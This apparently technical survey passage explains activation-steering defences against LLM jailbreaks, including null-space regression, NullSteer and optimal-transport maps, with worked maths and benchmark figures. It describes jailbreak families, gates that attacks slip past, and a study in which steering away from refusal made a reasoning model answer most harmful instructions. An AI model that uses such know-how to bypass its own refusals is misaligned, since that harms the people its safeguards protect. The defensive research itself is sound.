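Adding a family can also weaken protection against others. One of the detectors in that study compares each prompt with a stored set of benign and harmful examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 harmful examples with prompts shaped like the suffix attack. On Llama 3 8B, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral 7B, detection fell for both the suffix attack and the other families, whose average dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%. AlphaSteer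 showed no such trade-off in the test on Mistral, where its GCG score stayed between 8.1 and 8.8, but retesting the old families after adding a new one could reveal such losses.

### Choosing the layers

A steering map needs a layer where benign and harmful activations differ and where steering changes the reply. A layer can meet one condition but not the other. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreaks and benign prompts separate reliably at early layers, but *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that steering only the first 8 or 16 layers hardly changed how often models refused. The models in the second paper fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right, so the exact depths may not carry over to ordinary models.

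CAST can check a prompt at one layer and steer at others. AlphaSteer's matrix computes the steering vector from activations at the same layer it steers, so that layer must suit both purposes.

One way to choose the layers and steering strength is to sweep over both and measure how often the model refuses. For its fixed-steering baseline, *C-ΔΘ* used a published setting for Llama 3.1 8B, layers 17 to 24 of 32. For models without a published setting, it searched for a range of layers where steering made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts. Used alone, this criterion can select a layer where steering makes the model refuse all other prompts too.

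Sheng and colleagues fitted a map at each layer, computed the length of the steering vector it produced for benign and harmful prompts, and chose middle layers where the two sets of lengths overlapped little. The separation generally grew with depth. But separation shows only that the map's output differs between the two kinds of prompt, and a vector added close to the last layer leaves few later layers to turn it into a refusal. The candidate layers still need to be tested on generated replies.

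Steering several layers creates a mismatch with the training data if the activations were recorded from an unsteered model. The map at layer 18, for example, learns from unsteered activations, but at run time it receives activations that the map at layer 17 has already changed. The difference is small for benign prompts if the first map works, and large for jailbreaks. One can record each layer with the earlier maps switched on, or at least tune λ with all the maps active.

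### Steering the prompt or every generated token

Most methods record the activation at the last token of the prompt. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the activation at the last token can reflect the whole request. This token usually belongs to the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. The best position varies by model. Chen and colleagues used the last token for Mistral and Qwen, but the third from last for Llama 3 8B. The position must be the same for refused and answered prompts, because otherwise r also contains the difference between two template tokens.

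Steering can act on token positions that the training data did not include. For example, *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes a fixed-vector baseline that takes its vector from the last prompt token and adds it at every position. A steering map fitted only on last-token activations can add almost nothing at the last token of every benign prompt and still add a large vector in the middle of a recipe or a computer program, because it was never fitted on such tokens.

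Steering only the prompt, as *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) does, avoids part of this problem. The model stores information from each prompt token and reuses it while generating the reply, so the steering still affects the reply indirectly. Steering every generated token also affects the reply directly, but it gives the gate many more chances to misfire. If the gate misfired independently on one token in a thousand, a 500-token answer would have a 39% chance of at least one misfire. Real misfires probably come in clusters, and a single one may do no harm.

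In the study of masked diffusion models, steering the prompt tokens produced most of the effect on refusal, and steering the response tokens as well increased it. Prompt-only steering is therefore a sensible first choice for a map. If it proves too weak, the map can also be applied to generated tokens, but the benign training set should first include activations from the model's own answers.

### Models that reason before they answer

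A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its final answer, which puts hundreds of tokens between the end of the prompt and the decision to refuse. Yang and colleagues studied how this affects steering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 100 harmful instructions that the model refused and steered it away from refusal with a fixed vector, computed at the end of the prompt. They then varied what happened to the reasoning:

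| Steering | Reasoning | Harmful instructions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| On | Original text, kept fixed | 39% |
| On | Removed | 70% |
| On | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| None | Text from the steered run | 48% |

With the original reasoning in place, steering changed the decision in only 39 cases, and a vector computed at the end of the reasoning changed it in only 43. The steering acted on all token positions, so the written reasoning was what kept the model refusing. When the model could write new reasoning under steering, both the new reasoning and the steering moved it toward answering. The new reasoning still led to 48 harmful answers after steering was removed.

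This result comes from steering a single 8-billion-parameter model away from refusal, whereas a defence steers towards it. If the result also holds in that direction, a defence that starts steering only after the reasoning will often fail, because the reasoning will already contain an argument for answering. The defence would therefore need to steer the model while it reasons.

For reasoning models, the benign set needs activations from the reasoning on ordinary tasks, since a map that disturbs a long calculation can spoil the answer without causing a refusal. The harmful set needs labels for both the reasoning and the final answer. In one unsteered example from Yang and colleagues, the model listed several methods of breaking into an official's email account in its reasoning, then refused to explain how to do it. Sheng and colleagues say that AlphaSteer's effectiveness on reasoning models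 is unknown.

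## Fitting a map that vanishes on benign prompts: null-space regression

Once the benign and harmful activations are on file, AlphaSteer fits its steering map by linear algebra alone. Each steered layer needs one eigendecomposition and one regression, with no gradient descent. The map is a matrix Δ that multiplies the activation:

h → h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be zero on benign prompts and equal to r on harmful ones. They treat the first requirement as a constraint, which rules out most matrices, then use regression to find the remaining matrix that best meets the second.

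### Finding what benign prompts leave unused

Write the benign activations side by side as the columns of a matrix H_b. For Llama 3.1 8B, H_b has 4,096 rows and one column per prompt. The constraint is

ΔH_b = 0

Each number in Δh is the dot product of h with one row of Δ. For Δh to be zero on every benign activation, every row of Δ must be perpendicular to all of those activations, which means the rows must lie in the null space of the benign activations.

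AlphaSteer finds this null space from the uncentred covariance matrix C = H_bH_bᵀ. C is 4,096 × 4,096 regardless of the number of prompts, and a program can compute it batch by batch without storing the activations. C has the same null space as the activations. If Cx = 0 for some direction x, then xᵀCx = 0 too. Since xᵀCx is the sum of the squared dot products of x with the benign activations, each of those dot products must be zero.

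The eigendecomposition of C gives 4,096 perpendicular directions of length one, each with an eigenvalue:

eigenvalue of u = sum of (u·h)² over the benign activations

Each eigenvalue measures how large the benign activations' components are along its direction, so an eigenvalue of zero means no benign activation has any component in that direction.

"Uncentred" means that C is computed without first subtracting the average benign activation. An ordinary covariance matrix subtracts it, and so measures only how benign prompts differ from one another. Suppose the benign activations are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). They differ only along (1, −1, 0), so (1, 1, 0) would be in the null space of an ordinary covariance matrix, even though both activations have a component along it. A map that used this direction as input would steer both benign prompts.

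Let Û be the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. Then P = ÛÛᵀ projects an activation h onto the null space, removing the part of h that lies in the span of the benign activations. AlphaSteer sets Δ = Δ̃P. For a benign activation, Ph = 0, so the push is zero for any matrix Δ̃.

The constraint applies to the map's input, and the steering vector it outputs can point in any direction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* describes AlphaSteer as projecting candidate steering directions onto the null space, but P acts on the incoming activation. If P acted on r instead, it would remove any part of r that lies along directions present in benign activations, and that part may be needed to cause a refusal.

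### Sending the leftovers to r

Now write the harmful activations as the columns of a second matrix, H_m, and let R be a matrix with the same number of columns, each one a copy of r. AlphaSteer chooses Δ̃ to minimise

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + α‖Δ̃P‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term measures how far the pushes on harmful prompts fall from r. The second is a ridge penalty, which discourages large entries in the matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives

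Δ̃(PH_mH_mᵀP + αP) = RH_mᵀP

and the solution is

Δ̃ = RH_mᵀP (PH_mH_mᵀP + αP)⁺

The bracket has no ordinary inverse, because P sends all the benign directions to zero. The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which inverts the bracket within the null space and returns zero elsewhere.

The same solution is easier to compute in the coordinates of the null space, where an ordinary inverse exists if α is positive. For each layer, the whole fit is then:

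1. Add up C = H_bH_bᵀ over the benign prompts.
2. Eigendecompose C and put the unused directions into Û.
3. Compute r from the refused and answered prompts.
4. Express the harmful activations in the unused directions: Z = ÛᵀH_m.
5. Solve Δ = RZᵀ(ZZᵀ + αI)⁻¹Ûᵀ, where I is the identity matrix.
6. At run time, add λΔh to each activation.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have three numbers, benign activations span the first two axes, and r = (1, 0, 0). The only unused direction is the third axis, so P keeps the third number and sets the others to zero. The only harmful activation is (1, 1, 2), and its leftover is (0, 0, 2).

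With no penalty, the fitted matrix must map (0, 0, 2) to r. The smallest such matrix multiplies the third number by 0.5 and outputs that multiple of r. With a penalty of α = 1, the multiplier drops to 2/(2² + 1) = 0.4, so the matrix maps the harmful activation to only 0.8r.

| Activation | Third number | Push with α = 0 | Push with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, (1, 1, 2) | 2 | r | 0.8r |
| Any benign training activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
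| New benign, (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.1r | 0.08r |
| New benign, (0.5, 0.5, −0.2) | −0.2 | −0.1r | −0.08r |

The last two rows are benign prompts that lie slightly outside the training span. The first gets a small push towards refusal, and the second gets an equally small push away from it.

In this example the penalty only rescales the map, and λ = 1.25 would cancel the rescaling. The penalty does more when harmful prompts differ from benign ones in several ways. For example, there could be a fourth axis that the benign training prompts also leave unused, with harmful activations at (1, 1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0.1). With no penalty, the map multiplies the third number by 0.5 and the fourth by 10, so both harmful prompts get r. A new benign prompt with 0.1 on the fourth axis also gets r. With α = 1, the multiplier on the fourth axis drops from 10 to 0.099, and both the new benign prompt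 and the second harmful one get only about 0.01r.

More generally, the penalty shrinks the fit along each main direction of the harmful leftovers by the factor c/(c + α), where c is the sum of the leftovers' squared components along that direction. Sheng and colleagues set α = 10, so a direction with c = 90 keeps 90% of its fit, and one with c = 1 keeps 9%. Because c is a sum over prompts, doubling the harmful set roughly doubles c, and the same α shrinks the fit less. An α that suits one model may also be wrong for another with longer activations.

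### Why small eigenvalues count as zero

In real data, the exact null space usually contains only the zero vector. AlphaSteer trains on about 14,000 benign prompts, and Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions. With that many varied activations, every direction has a nonzero component in at least one of them, so every eigenvalue is above zero. P would then be the zero matrix, and the map would output zero for every prompt, including harmful ones.

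Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest p% of the eigenvalues as zero, with p = 60. For Llama, the map then ignores the 1,638 directions in which benign prompts' activations are largest and uses only the other 2,458.

The two-number model from earlier sections has the same problem. Its two benign prompts, the yoga question at (1, 2) and the Python question at (3, 1), already span the plane, so no direction is unused. The matrix C has the eigenvalues 13.1 and 1.9. Counting the smaller one as zero lets the map read one direction, approximately (−0.53, 0.85). With no penalty and the jailbreak as the only harmful prompt, the fit gives:

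| Prompt | Component along the readable direction | Push | Steering causes refusal when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, (2, 6) | 4.05 | r | λ > 0.5 |
| Yoga question, (1, 2) | 1.18 | 0.29r | λ > 2.6 |
| Python question, (3, 1) | −0.73 | −0.18r | never |

Any λ between 0.5 and 2.6 separates the jailbreak from both benign prompts. But the map no longer leaves the benign prompts unchanged, even though both were in its training set.

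Sheng and colleagues found that 95.9% to 99.3% of the squared length of real benign activations lies in the protected directions. The remaining 0.7% to 4.1% of the squared length corresponds to 8% to 20% of the length, so the leftovers are not negligible. Benign prompts get a small push both because their leftovers are short and because they mostly point in different directions from the leftovers of harmful prompts.

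Choosing p is therefore a trade-off. A larger p gives the regression more directions for detecting harm, but benign prompts use some of those directions too. A smaller p protects benign prompts better but removes more of what distinguishes harmful ones, so the regression has to magnify the small differences that remain, unless the penalty prevents it. The rule also fixes only the number of readable directions, not how much benign prompts use them, so the same p can leak more at one layer than at another. Measuring the leftover share on held-out benign prompts at each layer would show this before any steering.

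### A full matrix with a single direction

AlphaSteer stores a full matrix, which could in principle push each prompt in its own direction. Its regression target prevents that. Every column of R is the same vector r, so R = r1ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. Substituting this into the solution gives

Δ = rwᵀ, with w = Û(ZZᵀ + αI)⁻¹Z1

and therefore

Δh = (w·h) r

This matrix has rank one, so the push is always along r, and the input changes only the size of the push, through the linear gate w·h. In the three-dimensional example, w was (0, 0, 0.5) without the penalty and (0, 0, 0.4) with it.

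So AlphaSteer belongs with the maps that have a fixed direction and a variable size. For Llama, the 16.8 million numbers in each layer's matrix reduce to 8,192, with 4,096 in w and 4,096 in r. At two bytes per number, that takes 16 kilobytes per layer instead of 34 megabytes. At run time, one dot product and one scaled addition replace a matrix multiplication and give the same output apart from rounding.

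The gate does not depend on r, because the formula for w contains only the benign activations (through Û), the harmful activations and α. One can therefore replace r with a better refusal direction without refitting the gate. Mislabelled refusals, which can badly distort r, also do not affect the gate as long as every prompt in the harmful set is really harmful.

The gate w·h can be negative. This may do no harm for a benign prompt, and AdaSteer pushes safe-looking prompts towards compliance by design. But a jailbreak with a negative w·h is also pushed away from refusal, and raising λ makes that push larger. Replacing the gate with max(0, w·h), as MARS does with its projection, would prevent this. The gate also has no upper limit, so a prompt whose leftover is twice as long as a typical harmful one in the same direction gets 2r, which could be enough to damage the text.

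A second form of the solution explains what happens with unfamiliar attacks. The vector w is always a weighted sum of the harmful training leftovers:

w = a₁Ph₁ + a₂Ph₂ + … + aₙPhₙ

The size of the push on a new prompt h is then the same weighted sum of the dot products between h's leftover and each training leftover. If a new jailbreak's leftover is perpendicular to all of them, the jailbreak gets no push at any strength. If its leftover is only weakly similar to them, it gets a weak push, which a higher λ can strengthen, but this somewhat worsens results on benign prompts. AlphaSteer's poor transfer in Chen and colleagues' test on held-out attack families is consistent with this.

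*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* compared AlphaSteer with its own gate on reducing toxic text in three models, and AlphaSteer did worse, most clearly on Qwen2.5 7B. The paper attributes this to overfitting, because the number of learnable parameters grows with the square of the activation's width. The matrix does have that many entries, but because it is rank-one, the regression effectively fits only w, whose size grows in proportion to the width.

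Overfitting is still possible at this smaller scale, as with any gate that takes the whole activation as input. With Llama, w can vary in 2,458 directions, but Sheng and colleagues' harmful set has only 2,000 prompts, so α should be chosen on held-out prompts.

A shortage of benign data may explain the toxicity result better. The other methods in the main toxicity experiment used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. If AlphaSteer had the same 32 non-toxic sentences, their activations spanned at most 32 of the 3,584 dimensions in Qwen2.5 7B. The remaining eigenvalues would be zero only because there were no data, and new harmless text would have large components in directions where the map was not constrained to be zero. A wider model has more such directions, which fits the larger gap on the 7-billion-parameter model.

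The hard cut-off between protected and readable directions is also open to change. A gate could instead fit harmful activations to 1 and benign ones to 0 in a single regression:

w = (H_mH_mᵀ + βH_bH_bᵀ + αI)⁻¹H_m1

β sets how heavily steering a benign prompt is penalised relative to failing to steer a harmful one. AlphaSteer treats all the directions its map responds to alike, however often benign prompts activate them, whereas this version penalises each direction in proportion to its benign activation. It can also respond to a direction that benign prompts activate heavily if the harmful signal there is strong enough, but it does not fully protect benign prompts along any direction.

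### Tests on three language models

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer against seven jailbreak methods, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and chose λ separately for each model. The reported average defence success rates were 91.9% on Llama, 97.3% on Qwen and 98.2% on Gemma. The seven individual rates for Llama average 92.7%, so the reported average is slightly too low.

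Utility scores stayed close to those of the unsteered models. Llama's MATH500 score, for example, was within about one percentage point of its unsteered score.

In tests by Sheng and colleagues, neither the plain refusal vector nor CAST achieved this balance. CAST failed on mathematics, and the *Surgical* vector still moved benign activations.

These results come from the method's developers. Canesse and colleagues tested the method independently and measured losses of 2.5 to 10.3 percentage points on MMLU.

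### NullSteer: the same constraint for models that read images

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2026) adapts the method to models that take both images and text. Its version, NullSteer, builds P in the same way from benign image-text pairs. Both methods draw on AlphaEdit, a technique for changing individual facts in a model without disturbing what else it has learned.

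NullSteer uses a different regression target from AlphaSteer. Each column of R is the activation the model has when it gives a safe refusal for the same adversarial image with a different question. These columns differ, so the rank-one result for AlphaSteer does not apply. The learned matrix can have a rank above one, and the steering vector can change direction with the input.

The refusal activation is an odd regression target for an additive method. NullSteer adds λΔh to h, so a perfect fit with λ = 1 moves a harmful activation h to h plus the refusal activation. To reach the refusal activation itself, Δh would have to be the refusal activation minus h, as in MoRAS.

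NullSteer also adds a third term to the regression. For each harmful example, Zhu and colleagues hide the most influential parts of the image and record how much the activation changes. These changes form the columns of a matrix V, which they take to represent the harmful directions. The full objective is

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + α‖Δ̃P‖² + β‖Δ̃PH_m − V‖²

As written, the last term penalises the distance between the push and V. Minimising it draws the push towards V, which adds more of what the adversarial image contributed. The paper describes this term as suppressing the harmful directions, but removing that contribution would require −V as the target.

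The published solution does not minimise this objective either. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ̃ = (R + βV)H_mᵀP ((1 + β)PH_mH_mᵀP + αP)⁺

whereas the paper's formula has PH_mH_mᵀP + (α + β)P inside the bracket. The two agree when β = 0. Otherwise, where the harmful leftovers are large, the paper's formula gives a push about 1 + β times as long. These errors don't invalidate the measured results, which describe whatever map the code computed, but they make it hard to say why that map works.

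The ablation study adds to the puzzle. It used MiniGPT-4 and images whose pixels the attacker could change without limit:

| Terms in the regression | Toxicity score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty and refusal target R | 3.58% | 8.36% |
| Penalty and harmful directions V | 4.02% | 8.57% |
| All three | 2.89% | 7.32% |

Fitting the push to V alone worked almost as well as fitting it to refusals. If the code followed the formula, pushing activations further in the harmful directions prevented harmful answers. The code may have used the opposite sign, or any large push that leaves benign inputs unaffected may be enough to disrupt this kind of attack.

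For the main tests, Zhu and colleagues used MiniGPT-4 13B, Qwen2-VL 7B and LLaVA-1.5 13B, steering one layer in each. The attacks made small changes to an image's pixels, optimised so that the model would answer harmful text prompts shown with it. There were four limits on the size of the changes, from 16 brightness levels out of 255 to no limit. The strongest rival was ASTRA, which builds steering vectors by masking parts of adversarial images. The comparison also included a fixed refusal vector computed from text. Averaged over the four limits, the attack success rates on 110 jailbreak prompts were:

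| Defence | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 71.5% | 54.3% |
| Fixed refusal vector from text | 19.1% | 33.9% | 22.0% |
| ASTRA | 11.7% | 11.2% | 10.4% |
| NullSteer | 9.8% | 9.5% | 8.4% |

ASTRA had already achieved most of the improvement over the fixed vector. NullSteer beat ASTRA by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points in twelve separate comparisons, where one prompt out of 110 is 0.9 points. No single gap this small means much, although NullSteer was ahead in all twelve. The abstract reports an average reduction in attack success of over 15% on MiniGPT-4. This matches the relative reduction from ASTRA's 11.7% to NullSteer's 9.8%. Compared with the undefended model, the reduction was about 80%.

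The maps in that table were tested on the same kind of attack they were fitted to. Zhu and colleagues also fitted NullSteer to images with the smallest pixel changes and tested it on other attacks: different ways of optimising the pixels, harmful requests built into ordinary-looking images, and GCG strings in the text. In 30 comparisons with ASTRA across the three models, NullSteer had the lower attack success rate in 26 and tied in three.

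NullSteer trailed ASTRA in one comparison, on MiniGPT-4, where the attack writes the harmful text into the image as typography. The attack succeeded 11.57% of the time against NullSteer and 11.25% against ASTRA, a difference too small to matter. NullSteer's larger weakness was on Qwen2-VL, against images that combine a generated picture with typography. It reduced this attack's success rate only from 61.25% to 38.5%, and ASTRA did about as badly, at 40%. Neither map was trained on attacks of this kind.

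Ordinary performance hardly changed. On MM-Vet, a test of combined visual skills, MiniGPT-4 rose from 19.4 to 21.1, LLaVA fell from 32.6 to 31.2 and Qwen2-VL stayed at about 49. Compliance on XSTest rose by less than one percentage point in all three models. The full matrix multiplication added 0.4 milliseconds to MiniGPT-4's usual 173 milliseconds per token.

The null-space constraint may contribute little to this. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of benign activations used to compute P and found that utility stopped improving at about eight. Eight activations span at most eight of the several thousand dimensions in these models. A new benign prompt's activation could have components in nearly all the others, where P does not protect the prompt from steering.

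AlphaSteer, by contrast, lost a good deal of its benign performance when its training set shrank from 14,000 prompts to 3,000. The difference may lie in the attacks. Optimised pixels probably produce a pattern in the activations that no ordinary image produces, so a map fitted to that pattern would have little effect on benign inputs even with few benign training examples. Text jailbreaks use ordinary words, many of which also occur in benign prompts. If this explanation is right, NullSteer would need a far larger benign set to handle harmful requests that come with unaltered photographs.

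## Fitting an optimal-transport map from compliance to refusal

AlphaSteer's regression gives every harmful prompt the same target push, r. Optimal transport instead sets a target for the harmful prompts as a group. The source is the set of activations from jailbreaks that the model answers, and the target is the set of activations from harmful requests that it refuses. A transport map T moves each source activation so that the moved group has the same distribution as the target group. Of the many maps that do this, the optimal one has the smallest average of ‖T(h) − h‖² over the source.

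The steering map is then s(h) = T(h) − h, and adding it with strength λ gives

h → h + λ(T(h) − h) = (1 − λ)h + λT(h)

At λ = 1, each activation moves fully to the point the map assigns it, so the steering strength has a natural setting, which it lacks when steering with a fixed vector.

Chen and colleagues pose the transport problem from compliance to refusal, but train a potential on its dual form instead of using a formula.

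Any map that carries the source onto the target shifts source points by an average of the target mean minus the source mean. If r is computed from the same two groups, that average is r. Transport can therefore vary the shift from one jailbreak to another, but the average stays r.

### The formula for two Gaussians

A Gaussian distribution is a bell-shaped cloud, which its mean m and covariance matrix Σ describe completely. The covariance matrix records how much each number in the activation varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. If both groups are Gaussian, with means m_s and m_t and covariances Σ_s and Σ_t, the optimal map is affine:

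T(h) = m_t + A(h − m_s) = Ah + b, with b = m_t − Am_s

A = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2)

The power 1/2 means a matrix square root. The map subtracts the source mean, rescales the activations so that their covariance matches the target's, and adds the target mean. *SAKE* (2025), which uses this map to edit facts stored in a model, credits the formula to Knott and Smith (1984).

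Now suppose the two covariances are equal, so Σ_s = Σ_t = Σ. The bracket becomes Σ², its square root is Σ, and A reduces to the identity matrix. What remains is

T(h) = h + (m_t − m_s) = h + r

So fixed steering is the optimal-transport map for two groups that differ only in their means.

Real activations need not be Gaussian. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Suppression to Repair* that the same affine map still moves the source least among all affine maps that match the target's mean and covariance. However, the two groups may then differ in shape after the move.

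### A one-dimensional example

Let each activation be a single number x. Answered jailbreaks have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and refused requests have mean 4 and standard deviation 2. In one dimension A is the ratio of the standard deviations, so

T(x) = 4 + 2x

The map 4 − 2x would also produce the target distribution, but it reverses the order of the points and has an average squared movement of 25 instead of 17.

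| Prompt | x | Fixed steering, x + 4 | Transport, 4 + 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Jailbreak | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Benign | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Benign | −6 | −2 | −8 |
| Already refused | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Both methods give the jailbreaks an average of 4. Transport also moves them to 2 and 6, one standard deviation on either side of the target mean, whereas fixed steering doesn't change the distance between them.

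The map was fitted without the benign points. It moves a point at x by 4 + x, so the benign point at −3 moves 1 towards refusal and the one at −6 moves 2 away from it. These shifts are smaller than the 4 that fixed steering applies to both points, but only because the two fitted groups happen to have these spreads. If the refused requests had a standard deviation of 0.5, the map would send x to 4 + 0.5x and move the benign points 5.5 and 7 towards refusal, further than fixed steering does.

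### Keeping benign prompts still

"Least movement" applies only to the source activations. Benign activations appear in neither the means nor the covariances, so the map can still move them during ordinary use. Chen and colleagues therefore add a separate training term, with a very large weight, to shrink the push on benign activations.

Adding benign prompts to both the source and the target does not solve the problem, because optimal transport matches the two distributions without regard to which prompts are benign. Suppose jailbreaks are at 0, benign prompts at 2 and refused requests at 4, with equally many of each. Sending the jailbreaks to 4 and leaving the benign prompts at 2 gives a total squared distance of 4² + 0² = 16 for each jailbreak and benign prompt together. The total is only 2² + 2² = 8 if the jailbreaks go to 2 and the benign prompts go to 4. The optimal map would therefore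 make the model refuse the benign prompts and would move the jailbreaks to where the benign prompts had been. This arrangement is realistic, since AdaSteer found that benign prompts are closer to refusal than most jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B.

The map therefore needs a gate g(h), which gives s(h) = g(h)(T(h) − h). Published transport methods include three kinds of gate, but none was designed for this problem.

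*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) moves a number only if it lies between the smallest and largest values in the source data. If the jailbreaks in the example ranged from −2.5 to 2.5, this check would leave the two benign points and the refused request unmoved. But a real activation has thousands of numbers, and the check applies to each separately. Most of a benign prompt's numbers probably fall within the jailbreaks' range, so the map would still move them.

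ResOT, by Zhao and colleagues, scales its push with a gate based on the likelihood ratio of an activation under the source and target Gaussians. The push is stronger the more the activation resembles the source. In the example, the gate is 0.94 for a typical jailbreak at 0 and almost zero for the refused request at 4, so it avoids needlessly pushing requests that the model already refuses. The gate is also almost zero for the benign point at −6, but it is 0.91 for the benign point at −3, which resembles an answered jailbreak more than a refused request. A version for refusal would need a third distribution, fitted to benign prompts.

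*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* computes a support score, which measures how close a prompt lies to the source and target data, and compares it with the scores of held-out prompts of the kind the map was built for. This could avoid steering a mathematics problem that resembles neither group. The method might still steer a harmless question about killing a Python process, because its activation lies near those of harmful requests.

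AlphaSteer's gate w·h, limited to values between 0 and 1, is another candidate, since its fit uses benign prompts directly.

Results on toxic text give little evidence about how a refusal map will affect ordinary prompts. When a map moves toxic text towards non-toxic text, ordinary prompts already belong to the target group, so moving them further into it may do little harm. In a refusal defence, the target is refusal, so moving ordinary prompts towards it could make the model refuse requests it should answer.

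### Too few samples for a covariance

The Gaussian formula also needs more data than a defender is likely to have. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per activation, so a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. If 300 jailbreaks have worked on the model, their activations span at most 299 directions after subtracting their mean, and the estimated variance is zero in the other 3,797. The formula fails in those directions because it divides by the square root of the source variance, which is zero.

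A common fix is to add a small constant to every variance, but this can make the map move some activations very far. If the source samples have no variance in some direction and the target samples have a variance of 1, a constant of 0.0001 makes the map multiply deviations in that direction by √(1.0001/0.0001), or about 100. A new jailbreak prompt whose activation differs from the source mean by 0.5 in that direction would end up about 50 away from the target mean.

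Adding more data improves the variance estimates slowly. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, 16,384 samples (four per dimension) would still give estimates ranging from about 0.25 to 2.25 along the principal directions. Successful jailbreaks are also hard to collect, as Canesse and colleagues' screening showed.

The remedies all estimate fewer numbers, and they differ in which part of the covariance they give up.

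### One map per coordinate

Linear-AcT, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues, ignores how the numbers in an activation vary together. It fits a separate line to each coordinate, which takes 8,192 numbers per layer for Llama 3.1 8B. For each coordinate, it works as follows:

1. Sort the source values and the target values.
2. Pair the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. In one dimension, this pairing is the optimal transport.
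3. Fit a line through the pairs by least squares, T(x) = ωx + β.

If ã and b̃ are the sorted source and target values after subtracting their means, the slope that minimises the squared error is ω = Σãb̃ / Σã². The paper's printed formula incorrectly has Σb̃² in the denominator. For source values −1, 0 and 1 and target values 2, 4 and 6, the correct slope is 2, but the printed formula gives 0.5, so the map would halve the spread of the source values instead of doubling it.

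Linear-AcT fits the layers in order, recording each layer's activations with the maps for earlier layers applied. Its linear maps can be merged into the model's own linear layers so that steering adds no computation at run time, but a gate that depends on the whole activation would prevent this.

Linear-AcT can miss differences in how coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates rise together in answered jailbreaks, while in refusals one rises as the other falls. If each coordinate has the same mean and spread in both groups, Linear-AcT leaves the jailbreak activations unchanged.

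Rodríguez and colleagues tested the method on toxicity, not refusal. They had two models continue 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and compared Linear-AcT with Mean-AcT, which only adds the difference of means:

| | Gemma 2 2B: toxic replies | Gemma 2 2B: MMLU | Llama 3 8B: toxic replies | Llama 3 8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 53.1% | 5.80% | 65.3% |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 51.6% | 1.38% | 64.7% |
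| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 51.3% | 1.35% | 64.5% |

Matching the spread as well as the mean made no real difference to accuracy on TruthfulQA, where Linear-AcT scored higher than Mean-AcT by about 0.9 percentage points on Gemma and 0.3 on Llama. Linear-AcT's clearer advantage was that λ was easier to choose. When the goal was to make Gemma write about a given concept, Linear-AcT worked best near λ = 1, as the theory predicts, while Mean-AcT worked best near 2.5.

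*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced LinEAS, which keeps one line per coordinate but trains the lines in all layers together by gradient descent. Source prompts run through the steered model and target prompts through the unsteered one, and the loss compares the sorted values of each coordinate at every layer. Training can therefore account for how a map in an early layer affects later layers. An optional penalty pulls slopes towards 1 and constants towards 0, which leaves most coordinates unchanged.

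With only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS cut toxic replies from Gemma 2 2B by a factor of 5.5. On that model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it matched or beat an adapter fine-tuned with rewards from the same classifier that scored the test. These results also concern toxicity, not refusal. For refusal, end-to-end training is attractive because a builder can add a loss term that penalises movement of benign activations, which the closed formulas don't allow.

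### A map inside a small subspace

ResOT keeps the joint variation, but only in a few directions. With 16 directions, the covariance matrix has 136 distinct entries, which a few hundred samples can estimate reasonably well. Zhao and colleagues built ResOT to stop vision-language models from describing objects that are not in an image. It maps activations from captions with invented objects to activations from faithful captions of the same images.

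ResOT finds the main directions of each group and removes from the source directions whatever lies within the target's main directions. The strongest remaining directions form the columns of a matrix U. It then projects an activation onto them, z = Uᵀh, applies the Gaussian map there and adds the change back:

h → h + λ g(h) U(T(z) − z)

ResOT changes h only along these directions. To make the estimates more stable, it also shrinks each covariance matrix towards a matrix with equal variance in every direction.

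In tests on three vision-language models, ResOT reduced the share of captions with invented objects by between 13.9% and 46.8%. Zhao and colleagues did not test it on toxicity or refusal, and two of its features would cause problems in a refusal defence.

ResOT uses the same directions for its input and output, whereas AlphaSteer restricts only the input directions. If a builder chose U to avoid the main benign directions, ResOT could not steer along any part of r that lies in them. A fix would be to compute z from the protected subspace and choose the output directions separately.

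The map also has a constant term, m_t − Am_s, which is generally not zero. A benign activation with no component in the subspace has z = 0, and the map sends it to this constant. AlphaSteer's matrix has no constant term, so it sends zero to zero. Restricting a transport map to directions that benign activations don't use therefore does not by itself prevent it from changing them.

### Transport between clusters

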